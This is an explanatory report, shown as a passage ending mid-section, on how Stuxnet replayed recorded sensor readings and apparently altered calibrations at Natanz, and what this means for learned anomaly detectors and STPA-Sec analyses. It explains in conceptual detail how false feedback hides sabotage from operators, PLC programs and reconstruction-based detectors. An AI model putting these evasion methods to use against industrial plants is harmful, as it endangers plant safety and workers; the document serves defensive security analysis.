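# Replayed sensor readings in Stuxnet and what they mean for learned anomaly detectors

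## What are industrial control loops, learned anomaly detectors and STPA-Sec?

Stuxnet is a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The security company VirusBlokAda discovered it in June 2010, after an Iranian customer asked for help with a Windows machine that kept rebooting (Nourian and Madnick, 2014, *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*). One version of the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back while it manipulated the centrifuges. Security engineers call it replay when genuine earlier readings replace current ones.

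Replay has since become a wider concern because researchers now propose anomaly detectors that learn what is normal from a plant's own records. Such a detector may find nothing wrong if it is fed a recording of normal operation. There is no evidence that Natanz had such a detector, so any lesson from Stuxnet for these detectors is an inference. Whether that inference holds depends largely on where in the plant the false readings enter and what the detector compares them with.

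### One pressure loop, from the sensor to the screen

An industrial control loop might keep the gas in a steel vessel at about 5 bar. The 2023 guide to securing industrial systems from NIST, the US standards agency, divides any such installation into a process, which produces the output, and a controller, which keeps the process within its specification. Here the process is the vessel and its gas. A loop is closed when the output affects the controller's input. This one is closed because the pressure determines what the controller does next, which in turn changes the pressure.

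A sensor on the vessel turns the pressure into an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the sensor's range runs from 0 to 10 bar, 4 mA means 0 bar, 20 mA means 10 bar, and

pressure in bar = 10 × (current in mA − 4) / 16,

so a healthy 5 bar arrives as 12 mA. The current runs down a wire to a PLC (programmable logic controller), the industrial computer that reads sensors and commands valves, drives and other equipment. Electronics at the input convert the current into a whole number between 0 and 4095, and software then scales that number into engineering units. The security researcher Marina Krotofil (2017), in *Man In The SCADA*, gives the conversion for 12 mA as a count of 2048, or 50% of the range, and points out that different users of the same raw count may scale it differently.

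The PLC continuously repeats a short cycle. It copies its inputs into temporary storage, runs its program on the stored values and copies the results to its outputs. *Rocking The Pocket Book* (Krotofil, 2015) outlines this cycle for chemical plants. Suppose the program for this vessel has a single rule, which is to open the vent valve when the pressure is above 7 bar. Gas escapes, the pressure drops, the current drops with it, and the PLC shuts the valve again.

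The PLC also reports the same reading upwards to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, software that collects values from many controllers and shows them to operators. A data archive, called a historian, keeps a copy. If the plant has an anomaly detector, it usually sits at this level too. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) models a system in which the PLCs feed SCADA and SCADA feeds the detector, so the detector has no direct connection to the vessel.

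A reading can go wrong at every stage of this journey, and the stage decides who receives the false value.

| Where the reading changes | What changes | Who receives the false value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | its range setting or its calibration | PLC, operators, archive, detector |
| PLC input | the scaling, or the value in temporary storage | PLC program, operators, archive, detector |
| Link from PLC to SCADA | the reported value | operators, archive, detector |
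| Archive | the stored value | anyone who works from the archive, possibly the detector |
| Detector's own machine | the value the detector processes | detector |

The top two rows are the worst case for the vessel because the vent rule itself uses a false reading. In the later rows, the valve may work perfectly while everyone watching it sees false readings. That is still dangerous if an intruder has also changed the PLC's program, because the operators are then the last people who could notice. NIST's list of possible incidents includes sending operators inaccurate information, either to disguise unauthorized changes or to provoke the operators into a harmful action.

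Erba and colleagues focus on the link between the PLC and SCADA. Their attacker reaches this link by attaching a device to the plant network, intercepting traffic from a remote substation or compromising the PLC. They add that software flaws in the archive server or the detector's machine would also give the attacker access. Researchers pay less attention to the sensor end, though it may deserve more. Pressure sensors drift and need periodic recalibration, and according to a blog at the trade magazine Control Global, the tools used for this have Internet connections but no cyber security.

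### Four kinds of false feedback

False feedback is any reading that misreports the state of the process. Suppose the vent has stuck shut and the pressure in the vessel climbs from 8.0 to 9.0 bar over three readings. Here is what the operator would see on screen under four different falsifications.

| | First reading | Second reading | Third reading | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pressure | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | the vessel, now |
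| Replay | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | the vessel, on an earlier day |
| Frozen value | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | the vessel, at the last update |
| Altered calibration | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | the vessel, now, on the wrong scale |
| Computed value | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | a formula |

Replayed readings are old but real measurements that still contain the small fluctuations of a healthy process. A frozen value is a single old reading that stays in memory because nothing updates it. Someone can detect it by looking for a flat line, because a real pressure signal almost never stays perfectly constant.

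With altered calibration, the measurement is current but is converted to pressure incorrectly. In the table, someone has changed the top of the scale from 10 bar to 6. The reading still rises and falls with the vessel, so it looks live, but it never exceeds 6 bar and the 7-bar vent rule can never trigger. Computed values come from software rather than a sensor, and how convincing they are depends on how well the software imitates the process. A good imitation can even respond when the operator moves a valve, which a fixed recording cannot do.

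Apart from replay, none of this requires malice. Control Global's *False Process Sensor Data Can Be Catastrophic* describes a large factory where an analysis of raw sensor signals found more than half of the sensors dead or out of calibration, though the SCADA system had flagged nothing. This is a trade column about an unnamed plant, so the exact share deserves little weight, but the case illustrates how long many wrong readings can go unnoticed.

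### How a detector learns what is normal

A traditional alarm compares one reading with one limit, whereas a learned detector analyzes many readings together. The detector learns what is normal from data that engineers recorded while the plant ran normally.

To build a learned anomaly detector, engineers collect sensor readings and valve positions from a period of operation they trust and fit a model to them. One common model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses all the readings from a given moment into a few numbers and then reconstructs the full set from them. Those few numbers can't hold every reading separately, so the network has to use regularities in the data, such as the tendency of pressure to rise when gas flows in and the vent is shut. It therefore reconstructs combinations like those in its training data much better than strange ones. Other detectors predict the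 next readings from recent ones, but the remaining steps are similar.

In use, the detector compares what it received with what the model reproduced. The gap is the reconstruction error. Erba and colleagues study detectors that calculate it as a mean squared error over all *n* readings,

error = (1/*n*) × Σ (reproduced value − received value)²,

and the detector raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Put each reading on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the detector receive a pressure of 0.90, an inflow of 0.50 and a vent opening of 0. The model has never met such a high pressure with that inflow and rebuilds the three values as 0.55, 0.50 and 0.05. The squared differences are 0.1225, 0 and 0.0025, which average to about 0.042. If errors in normal operation stay under 0.002 and the threshold is 0.005, the alarm sounds. The whole calculation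 runs on the numbers that arrive, whatever the vessel is doing.

A detector's performance is measured by its recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of normal time steps that it flags by mistake. Erba and colleagues start with a detector that has a recall of 0.68 on WADI, a data set from a water distribution system, before anyone tries to hide the attacks. A detector could reach that recall by flagging part of every attack or by flagging some attacks completely and missing others, so the figure doesn't show what share of the attacks it caught.

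Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms. At one reading per second, or 86,400 a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give operators about 86 false alarms a day. Operators stop responding to alarms that are wrong that often. A recall figure is nearly meaningless without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every time step has perfect recall.

### Accidents as failures of control

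The operators, the PLC and the detector all depend on feedback. A school of safety engineering founded by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from this dependence. In its underlying theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident comes from inadequate control, meaning that the system as a whole did not enforce some constraint on its own behaviour, such as a limit on pressure. This can happen even if no part breaks, whereas older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures in which one broken part brings down the next.

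*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to illustrate an accident in which every component did what it was designed to do. Sensitive sensors on the lander's legs were meant to detect touchdown so that software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

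The lander's process model was wrong. A controller acts on its process model, which is its information about the state of the process. In a human operator this is a mental picture. In software it may be only a few variables, as Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Feedback keeps the model up to date. Leveson and Thomas list several ways in which it comes to differ from reality. The feedback may be wrong, late or missing, the design may never have provided for it, or the controller may misread correct feedback. In the pressure loop, a PLC that holds the value 5 bar for a vessel at 9 bar will correctly follow its rule and keep the vent shut.

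STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns the theory into a procedure that engineers can apply before anything goes wrong. It has four steps, which the pressure vessel can illustrate.

1. Define the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss might be a death and the hazard a vessel above its safe pressure. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint: the vessel must stay below that pressure.
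2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, commands and feedback. Commands point down from the operator through the PLC to the valve, and feedback points up. An arrow means only that a channel exists. The analyst does not assume that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback is true.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because the controller gives it in the wrong situation, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. One example is that the PLC does not open the vent while the vessel is above 7 bar.
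4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act in that way, or why a correct command would have no effect.

In the third step, Leveson and Thomas insist that an unsafe control action refer to the actual state of the process, never to the controller's belief about it. The example above therefore concerns a vessel that really is above 7 bar, whatever the screen shows. The false reading comes in at the fourth step, as one possible cause of the unsafe control action.

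STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, keeps the first three steps and adds deliberate causes to the fourth. For each piece of feedback, the analyst also asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept it. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced the method in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, where they mainly argued for starting with the vulnerable states that a threat would exploit and asking what in the wider system allowed those states to arise. Security teams usually start with threats and try to keep intruders out. A drifting sensor and a skilled intruder can both leave the vent shut at 9 bar, so a single constraint on the pressure feedback may guard against both. A drawback is that the analysis gives no probabilities. STPA considers worst cases and keeps an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard already exists.

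The size of STPA's advantage over older methods is less settled than its supporters sometimes suggest. The handbook reports that STPA found everything the traditional techniques found, and more, in every comparison. But Leveson wrote in 2026 that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the usual method in the process industry, and that the published ones have weaknesses. In the comparison she rates highest, an expert HAZOP team at a fertilizer plant produced 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that played a part in a later hydrogen fire. This evidence concerns accidents and does not show how well STPA-Sec anticipates attackers.

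Analysts use STPA to find out how a loss could happen. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the same ideas to a loss that has already happened, and analysts work back through the control structure to find out why the controls did not prevent it. Leveson's example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot. The CAST analysis examined the feedback available to the operators, while a conventional report might have stopped at operator error. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal its hot spots, and the operators had no indication of how fast the temperature was rising. Nourian and Madnick used CAST to study Stuxnet, where the operators received plenty of feedback, but it was false.

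## What did Stuxnet record, and who saw the recording?

Stuxnet contained two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside them and used the 21-second recording. The later one changed the speed of their rotors, and analysts disagree about whether it replayed anything. Popular accounts often merge the two attacks, so the recording seems to have hidden the speed changes.

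Most of what is known comes from Stuxnet's code. The two main analyses of it are by the security company Symantec and by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control-system security. Langner noted in 2011 that the code shows what Stuxnet was meant to do, but not what it did at Natanz.

### A protection system for fragile centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. One machine separates very little, so a plant connects many into a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10. Enriched uranium left at one end and depleted uranium at the other.

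Iran's IR-1 centrifuges broke constantly, but Iran could build them faster than they broke, so it kept the plant running. That required an unusual cascade protection system, which Langner reconstructed in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) from the code and from Iranian television footage. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves on its pipes. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the valves shut and technicians could replace it while its neighbours kept spinning. The valves had to shut within milliseconds, because a crashing rotor sends out a pulse of hot gas that can wreck other centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

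Shutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure there, which put more load on the remaining rotors. Iran therefore fitted every stage with an exhaust valve that released surplus gas into the kind of dump system that other enrichment plants keep for emergencies. A small, separate controller with its own pressure sensor opened each valve when the pressure rose above a set level, much like the vent rule for the vessel in the previous section.

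The Siemens S7-417 sat above all this. It was a large PLC that handled the valves and sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, and the overpressure attack ran on it.

### The overpressure attack in eight states

In November 2007 somebody submitted the oldest known version of Stuxnet to a malware-scanning service. Nobody recognized it until years later, when McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec identified it and described it in *Stuxnet 0.5*. They found that the attack code moved through eight states, advancing when certain conditions held.

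| State | What the code did | Time or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Wait | checked that the cascades were running steadily | could take about 30 days |
| 1. Record | stored snapshots of the PLC's inputs and outputs | 21 snapshots, one second apart |
| 2. Close centrifuge valves | began the replay and isolated most centrifuges | |
| 3. Take a low reading | opened valves at the end of one cascade and stored the pressure there for later replay | |
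| 4. Wait for pressure | let the pressure build up | more than five times the expected pressure near the feed, or a time limit of up to about two hours |
| 5. Open auxiliary valves | opened nearly all of a further set of valves | about 3 minutes |
| 6. Hold | continued the replay and blocked any change to the equipment | about 7 minutes |
| 7. Reset | cleared its data and returned to state 0 | |

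The long wait ensured that the recording showed a healthy plant. The valves had to stay unchanged for 300 snapshots, and most of the pressure readings that the code checked had to be in their expected range. At least one cascade also had to have operated for more than 35 days, or all the cascades for a combined total of more than 297 days.

In state 2 the code isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each affected cascade. It closed off every centrifuge in the two stages at either end, none in the feed stage, and between half and about four-fifths of those in the other stages, so gas kept coming in but had little or no way out. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank that studies nuclear programmes, offers an explanation for the target of five times normal pressure. It estimates that normal pressure at the rotor wall is 20 to 30 torr, which puts the target at 100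 to 150 torr. The gas turns solid at about 130 torr, and solid uranium could then start to build up on a spinning rotor and throw it off balance.

If state 4 ran for its maximum time, the replay lasted about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and the 21-second recording repeated about 380 times. A real process never repeats its small fluctuations exactly, so anyone who compared one stretch of data with the next could have found the loop, but there is no evidence that anyone at Natanz did.

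Some of the false pressure values came from outside the 21-second recording. The code took separate readings of normal and low pressure for later use, and if it failed to get the normal reading, it used hard-coded default values.

### The plant's own program received the recording

The replayed readings reached the PLC's program before they reached the screens in the control room. Langner's *417 attack code doing the man in the middle on the PLC* (2010) explains that a program on this series of PLCs can switch off the automatic refresh of the stored inputs and do the copying itself. Stuxnet used this legitimate feature to copy the true values unchanged between attacks and to write the recording into the stored inputs during an attack.

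The plant's program kept running during the attack, but on readings recorded beforehand. The SCADA screens took their values from the PLC, so operators and any alarm software received the same recording. The recording covered the whole input area, including valve positions, so the screens presumably kept showing the 110 isolated centrifuges as connected.

Only the attack code still used the true readings. Langner's *Recording input values for playback* (2010) stresses that this code needed the real state of the cascade to manipulate it. The correct pressure was available inside the PLC the whole time.

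Stuxnet also stopped the plant program's commands from reaching the valves, so the program could not have protected the centrifuges even with correct readings. Langner (2017), in *Stuxnet und die Folgen*, a revised German edition of the 2013 report, argues that the media made too much of the false values on the operators' screens. He considers the false values in the controllers far more important, because the protection operates there, in real time. This is convincing for a system that has to act in milliseconds, but the blocked commands would have disabled the PLC's part of that protection anyway. Because of the replay, the program also had no reason to raise an alarm, and the operators had no reason to intervene.

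### Why the pressure controllers needed a different deception

The replay could not affect the pressure controllers on the exhaust valves, because they read their own sensors rather than the stored copy in the S7-417. Without further interference, they would have opened the valves as the pressure rose, releasing the gas into the dump system.

The S7-417 could also operate these valves directly, for example when staff cleaned the plant, so the attackers could have kept them shut this way. But each pressure controller had a small display in the cascade hall, and Langner points out that a technician standing in front of it would have seen the real pressure.

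Langner therefore infers that the attackers altered the calibration. The controller model that Langner believes Iran used stores corrections for eleven points across the sensor's range and interpolates between them. If an intruder overwrites the corrections so that every signal converts to a normal pressure, the local display looks normal and the exhaust valve never opens.

The attackers would have had to do the same with the sensors at the entrance and exits of the cascade. With the flow blocked, those sensors would have shown very high pressure at the entrance and very low pressure at the exits, which would have stopped the gas supply and set off an alarm. Langner counts 21 pressure controllers per cascade in the attack code, 15 of them on exhaust valves.

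The change of calibration is much less certain than the replay. In 2013 Langner called it an assumption with some uncertainty left, and in 2017 he still wrote only that the code suggests it. Even the data link from the S7-417 to the pressure controllers is partly inferred, since that controller model has no built-in connection to the type of network the PLC used. McDonald and colleagues list no change of calibration among their eight states.

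The two sides also disagree about the valves. Symantec says the "auxiliary valves" control the flow into and out of each stage or the whole cascade. In a reply to Symantec, Langner argued that the first fifteen are the exhaust valves, because a control-room screen shows their pipes leading out of the centrifuges to a separate collecting line. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks most of the auxiliary valves could belong to the dump line, in which case opening them in state 5 would empty the cascade at the end of the attack. The Institute's reading supports Langner on the purpose of the valves, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with a calibration.

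If he is right, the attack combined two kinds of false feedback. Replay gave false readings to the PLC and everyone who relied on it, and altered calibration made the devices that had their own sensors measure incorrectly. Those devices took measurements independently of the PLC, but the PLC could rewrite their settings.

### Did the rotor-speed attack replay anything?

The second attack appeared in 2009 and targeted a different PLC, the smaller Siemens S7-315. One S7-315 controlled the rotor speeds of a whole cascade through frequency converters, which are power supplies that set the speed of a motor. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) describes how the code first monitored the speeds for about 13 days. Two hours later, it commanded the converters to go from their normal frequency of about 1,064 Hz up to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. About 27 days after that, it commanded them down to 2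 Hz and then back to 1,064 Hz, in a run that lasted 50 minutes. The first run would have taken the rotors from roughly 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute, and the second would have slowed them almost to a standstill. Too much speed strains a rotor, and slowing down and speeding up again takes it through speeds at which it vibrates and may break.

Symantec and Langner agree that the plant's own program did not run during these attacks. Stuxnet suspended it, so there was no need to supply it with false readings. They disagree about the readings sent to WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software.

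According to the dossier, Stuxnet recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC by intercepting the functions that software on a Windows computer uses to exchange data with the PLC. Langner maintains that there was no playback. SCADA software reads the speeds from the PLC's memory, which the plant's program has to keep up to date. In his account, once the program stopped, the last values from before the attack remained in memory. This report calls these frozen values.

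Langner calls the playback story the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. One reason he gives is that the S7-315 has no simple way to switch off the automatic refresh, so the method from the overpressure attack could not work there. He also sees no need for a recording, because a healthy rotor turns at a constant speed and an unchanging reading would look correct.

The argument about the refresh rules out a replay inside the PLC, but not on the Windows computer, where Symantec places the playback. The argument from need makes a playback there unnecessary but doesn't exclude it, and in principle Stuxnet could have both frozen the values and played back a recording. Still, the dossier devotes only a few sentences to the playback, while Langner explains step by step how the frozen values arise. A misunderstanding is also plausible, because the code on the PLC did record frequencies,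 to decide when to attack. Langner's version is better supported, although the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

If Symantec is right, the false values arose on the infected computer, so a defender could have avoided them by connecting a clean computer to the same PLC. If Langner is right, even a clean computer would have received the old speed from the PLC. Searching for flat lines would have helped little, since this variable is normally flat. A counter that the plant's program increased every cycle would have exposed the problem at once, because the counter would have stopped too.

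Perhaps nobody saw these values. Langner found no WinCC screen in the photographs and videos from Natanz, though the software may have run elsewhere in the plant.

Stuxnet also hid its code from the engineers who maintained the PLCs. The dossier reports that when somebody used an infected computer to inspect the program on a PLC, Stuxnet removed its own code from the copy it returned. The original program would have looked intact to the engineer. Langner still thinks that experienced engineers would eventually have noticed, for example by using their software's diagnostic functions, that the program stopped for up to an hour.

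### Evidence that Stuxnet did not falsify

The Institute for Science and International Security considers the vibration sensors the most important sensors for detecting a crash. During the rotor-speed attack, Stuxnet left the cascade protection system alone, so these sensors could still trigger the isolation of a failing centrifuge. During the overpressure attack, their signals probably passed through the S7-417, where the recording would have replaced them. Langner believes that the attack code used the true vibration readings to stop before too many centrifuges failed. This remains his interpretation, because the conditions that McDonald and colleagues list for ending the wait in state 4 concern only pressure, valve positions and time.

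Software could not hide the sound of the rotors. Stuxnet could synchronize six cascades, so up to 984 centrifuges might have slowed down and sped up together. In 2013 Langner thought that staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection, and by 2017 he wrote that it must have been audible in the hall. But the change in speed may have been smaller than the commands imply. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggest that the rotors may have lost less than 200 Hz before the slow-down attack ended. Even a loss of 100 Hz would have lowered the pitch by about 9%. The overpressure attack did not change the speed of the rotors, so staff could not have detected it from a change in pitch.

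Broken centrifuges were also real evidence, but they had an obvious innocent explanation, because Iranian engineers had seen rotors fail from the beginning. Control-room screens showed an isolated centrifuge as a grey dot, and official photographs from 2008 show two grey dots in a cascade that was still running. According to Langner, the attackers counted on such failures and tried to make sabotage look like poor reliability. He estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack.

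The network traffic also contained a clue, because an infected WinCC computer asked the PLCs every five seconds for data that the plant's own program didn't contain. Langner's team noticed this traffic in its laboratory and thinks that a careful investigation at Natanz would have found it within hours. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the Iranian team had done no tests of its own in 2010 and had followed his published findings.

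### How much damage did the attacks cause?

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security derived it from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited Natanz. Iran removed and replaced about that many centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Natanz had 8,692 installed at its peak. At the usual failure rate of up to 10% a year, it would lose up to about 870 in a whole year, so losing about 1,000 in a short time was unusual. Module A26 was the worst affected, with 11 of its 18 cascades disconnected by February 2010. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that the institute believed Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges deployed.

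The timing fits the rotor-speed attack, and so do the frequencies in its code. Officials had given the IR-1's normal frequency as 1,064 or 1,065 Hz, and 1,410 Hz is close to the speed at which its aluminium rotor would fly apart. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used either of the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for. The IAEA did not know which makes Iran had installed. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have caused the losses in module A26, although it would be odd for them to run for so long before failing. It is also unclear how fast the rotors turned during an attack, or whether other safety systems intervened. Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation for the losses, but nobody has published plant records that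 would confirm it.

The estimate of 1,000 replaced centrifuges is even weaker evidence about the attack that used the 21-second recording. The version of Stuxnet with that attack stopped infecting new computers in July 2009, before the losses occurred. PLCs that already carried its code might have continued to run it, but nothing links the replaced centrifuges to overpressure.

The only evidence for that attack is scattered hints from earlier years. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that the overpressure could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18%, if those in the feed stage survived. Up to 20% of the centrifuges did fail in the plant's first phase of operation, but the institute adds that incompetent operation could explain this just as well. It also found that the cascades used more gas than their output required during most of 2007,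 and again from late 2008 into 2009. Some of that gas may have gone into the dump system, where several tonnes of enriched uranium ended up.

Langner regards the gas in the dump system as a sign that the overpressure attack had some effect. This is weak evidence, because the exhaust valves also sent gas there whenever ordinary failures raised the pressure. McDonald and colleagues leave the question open, but note that the attackers later switched to manipulating rotor speeds, which suggests the first method had not fully achieved what they wanted. Nobody outside the operation knows how many PLCs at Natanz ever ran the code with the recording.

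## What do system-theoretic analyses of Stuxnet blame and recommend?

During the overpressure attack, the same recording reached the plant's own program and its operators, so both had a wrong process model. The main system-theoretic study of Stuxnet, a CAST analysis by Nourian and Madnick of MIT, blames the plant's design, in which controllers accepted commands and readings without checking where they came from or whether they were true. That diagnosis is sound, but the two remedies the study discusses most would probably not have exposed the replay.

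Nourian and Madnick released a working paper in 2014 and a revised journal version in 2018. Only the journal version mentions that Stuxnet recorded normal operation and played it back. It also gives a new reason for one of the remedies, which makes that remedy much stronger.

### The plant as the analysts drew it

Nourian and Madnick divide the enrichment plant into three subsystems. The first contains the operators' screens, the control algorithms and the verification systems. The second contains SCADA, the PLCs and the device controllers, and the third is the network that connects everything. In the top control loop, an operator enters a command on a screen, which passes it to SCADA, and SCADA returns the result for the operator to verify.

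Nourian and Madnick then split SCADA into three controllers. One keeps the centrifuges at the desired speed, one monitors the level of enrichment and one collects the sensor data. A more detailed diagram of how the three interact contains sixteen control loops, and Nourian and Madnick trace most of the problems to five of them.

The study describes a much simpler plant than the one Langner reconstructed, leaving out the cascade protection system, the exhaust valves and the pressure controllers with their own sensors. It also combines the recording from one of the two attacks with the speed commands from the other. According to the study, Stuxnet recorded a full operation cycle and played it back before doing any harm, whereas McDonald and colleagues found that the replay ran during the attack. The study also states that most of the centrifuges broke down, which is far above the usual estimate.

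These errors weaken the recommendations more than the diagnosis, which they barely affect because it depends only on the fact that false readings reached the controllers and nothing in the plant detected them.

### Five threats and 35 causes

Nourian and Madnick widen STAMP's "hazards" to "threats", which also cover safe states the operators did not want, such as a centrifuge spinning at a safe speed nobody requested. They find five threats and derive a constraint from each.

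| Threat | With Stuxnet | What the plant needed |
|---|---|---|
| T1. Controllers receive false results | SCADA showed normal values, so operators did not recognize the damage | correct results at all times, and a controller that verifies the results of every device |
| T2. The plant carries out the attacker's commands | centrifuges ran at speeds that no operator had requested | a controller that checks whether the plant is doing what the operators requested |
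| T3. Controllers cannot see the malicious operation | the false results hid T2 from SCADA | detection of tampering with operations or communication |
| T4. The whole system is blind to what the centrifuges are doing | nothing verified or authenticated the sensor results | the same detection of tampering |
| T5. Results arrive late | Stuxnet could have delayed results but did not | results that arrive on time |

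T1, T3 and T4 overlap a good deal. The replay is a case of T1, and the other two are mostly its consequences.

The next step is to look in each loop for whatever allowed these threats. This produces 35 causes, which Nourian and Madnick also call threats. For example, every loop lacks a check on the inputs to its operations, which contributes to T2. The 35 causes fall into five categories:

- Components do not verify their inputs and outputs.
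- Nothing verifies who issued a command or who received it.
- Nothing predicts the effects that loops at other levels will produce.
- Nothing verifies that the software in SCADA, the PLCs and the devices is authentic.
- The components have no secure tunnel for their communication.

The software category addresses the attack most directly, because Stuxnet worked by adding its own code to the PLCs. A check that detected this code would have exposed both attacks, but it would have had to run where Stuxnet could not interfere, since infected computers showed engineers a clean copy of the program. The study covers this category only briefly and concentrates on verifying results and securing links.

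Nourian and Madnick also claim that older methods would have missed these threats. Their main example is FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail, rate each failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings. An FMEA counts a healthy sensor that responds to requests as safe, so it would overlook a malicious speed command from an authorized source. In a set of slides, Leveson (2019) argues more generally that such methods assume that a component acts the same alone as in the whole system, and that engineers can examine interactions two at a time.

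This claim is persuasive for the combination of events in Stuxnet, because the harmful command and the false reading came together and FMEA considers one failure at a time. It is less persuasive for the false reading alone. A competent analyst using FMEA could list "the sensor shows normal pressure when the pressure is high" as a failure mode and work out who would be misled. Nourian and Madnick also dismiss STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist that software engineers use to find threats such as spoofing and tampering, because it ignores control loops. But using it would have raised the possibility of false sensor data. They did not carry out an FMEA or a STRIDE analysis of the same plant, so their claim is untested.

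### A simulation predicts the readings that Stuxnet replayed

The study's main remedy is a result verification controller, which would simulate the operation the operators requested and compare the simulated results with the ones it received. A large difference would suggest tampering.

Here is how that comparison would have gone in the two attacks. The pressures are multiples of the normal value.

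| | Rotor-speed attack | Overpressure attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the requested operation | 1,064 Hz | 1 |
| Reading that the verifier receives | 1,064 Hz | about 1 |
| Value that the attack aimed for | 1,410 Hz | more than 5 |
| Difference that the verifier calculates | 0 Hz | about 0 |
| Difference between the attack's target and the simulation | 346 Hz | more than 4 |

The verifier does not detect Stuxnet's false readings because they were recorded during normal operation, which is what the simulation predicts. A more accurate simulation would not help, because it would match the recording even more closely.

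The check would work against a cruder attacker who changed the speed without falsifying the readings. It might also work if operators requested something new during a replay, because the simulation would then stop matching the recording. Stuxnet made such a request less likely by waiting until the cascades were running steadily.

The study is also inconsistent about whether the plant already had such a check. It describes an automatic verification algorithm that runs a simulation for each operation, but later says that the original design did not include result verification. There is no evidence that Natanz had such an algorithm. Perhaps Nourian and Madnick mean that the existing check covered only the final results shown to operators, and that every device needed its own. But more checks would not help if they all took their readings from the same infected PLC.

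In a single phrase, the journal version recommends a possible repair, "local verifiers independent of the control structure flow". If this means that a verifier measures the rotor speed itself, with a sensor whose signal does not pass through the PLC, it would compare the simulated 1,064 Hz with the true speed and raise the alarm. In the working paper, Nourian and Madnick also recommended verifiers at this low level, but only on the weaker ground that verification is easier where fewer parties are involved. Even the journal version does not specify what a local verifier would measure or how its results would reach the operators.

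A learned detector that gets its readings from the PLC is a result verifier of this kind. It also compares expected values with received ones, though its model comes from plant records instead of an engineer's simulation. It is therefore vulnerable in the same way if the PLC sends it a recording of normal operation.

### A secure link can carry false readings

The other main remedy is to secure communication. Nourian and Madnick note that the sensors had no secure channel to the controllers, so Stuxnet could modify results in transit. They recommend authentication between components, using cryptographic signatures or an encrypted tunnel. They also recommend it because, even if the lower loops verified their results, malware could send false results to the higher loops before the verification finished.

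Authentication proves that a message came from a particular device and wasn't changed in transit, which would help against an intruder on the network between two devices. In the overpressure attack, however, the true readings reached the PLC intact, and the attack code then replaced them with recorded ones in the PLC's memory. Authenticating the sensors' messages would not have revealed a change made after they arrived. The PLC would then have signed the recorded readings with its own key before sending them to SCADA, so they would have passed authentication there too.

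The same applies to the rotor-speed attack. If Langner is right that old speeds stayed frozen in the PLC's memory, the PLC would have signed them. If Symantec is right, Stuxnet falsified the speeds on the infected Windows computer, where a secure link from the PLC would already have ended.

Signing readings at the sensor would fix much of this. If each sensor used a key that the PLC did not have, the PLC could still withhold readings but could not alter them unnoticed. An uncompromised computer would have to check the signatures, and each message would need a timestamp or counter so that the computer could detect replayed readings. The plant would also need digital sensors, because a plain 4–20 mA signal can't carry a signature.

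Even signing the readings would have protected only the operators, because the plant's program ran on the infected PLC and would still have worked from the recording. If the attackers also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, as Langner believes, signing would not have corrected those readings, because they would already have been wrong when they were signed.

### Why the operators could not deduce the truth

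Both remedies fail for the same reason. A second analysis, *A Modal Model of Stuxnet Attacks on Cyber-physical Systems* (Howser and McMillin, 2014), states it formally using the concept of nondeducibility. A fact is nondeducible for an observer who cannot work it out from everything they can see.

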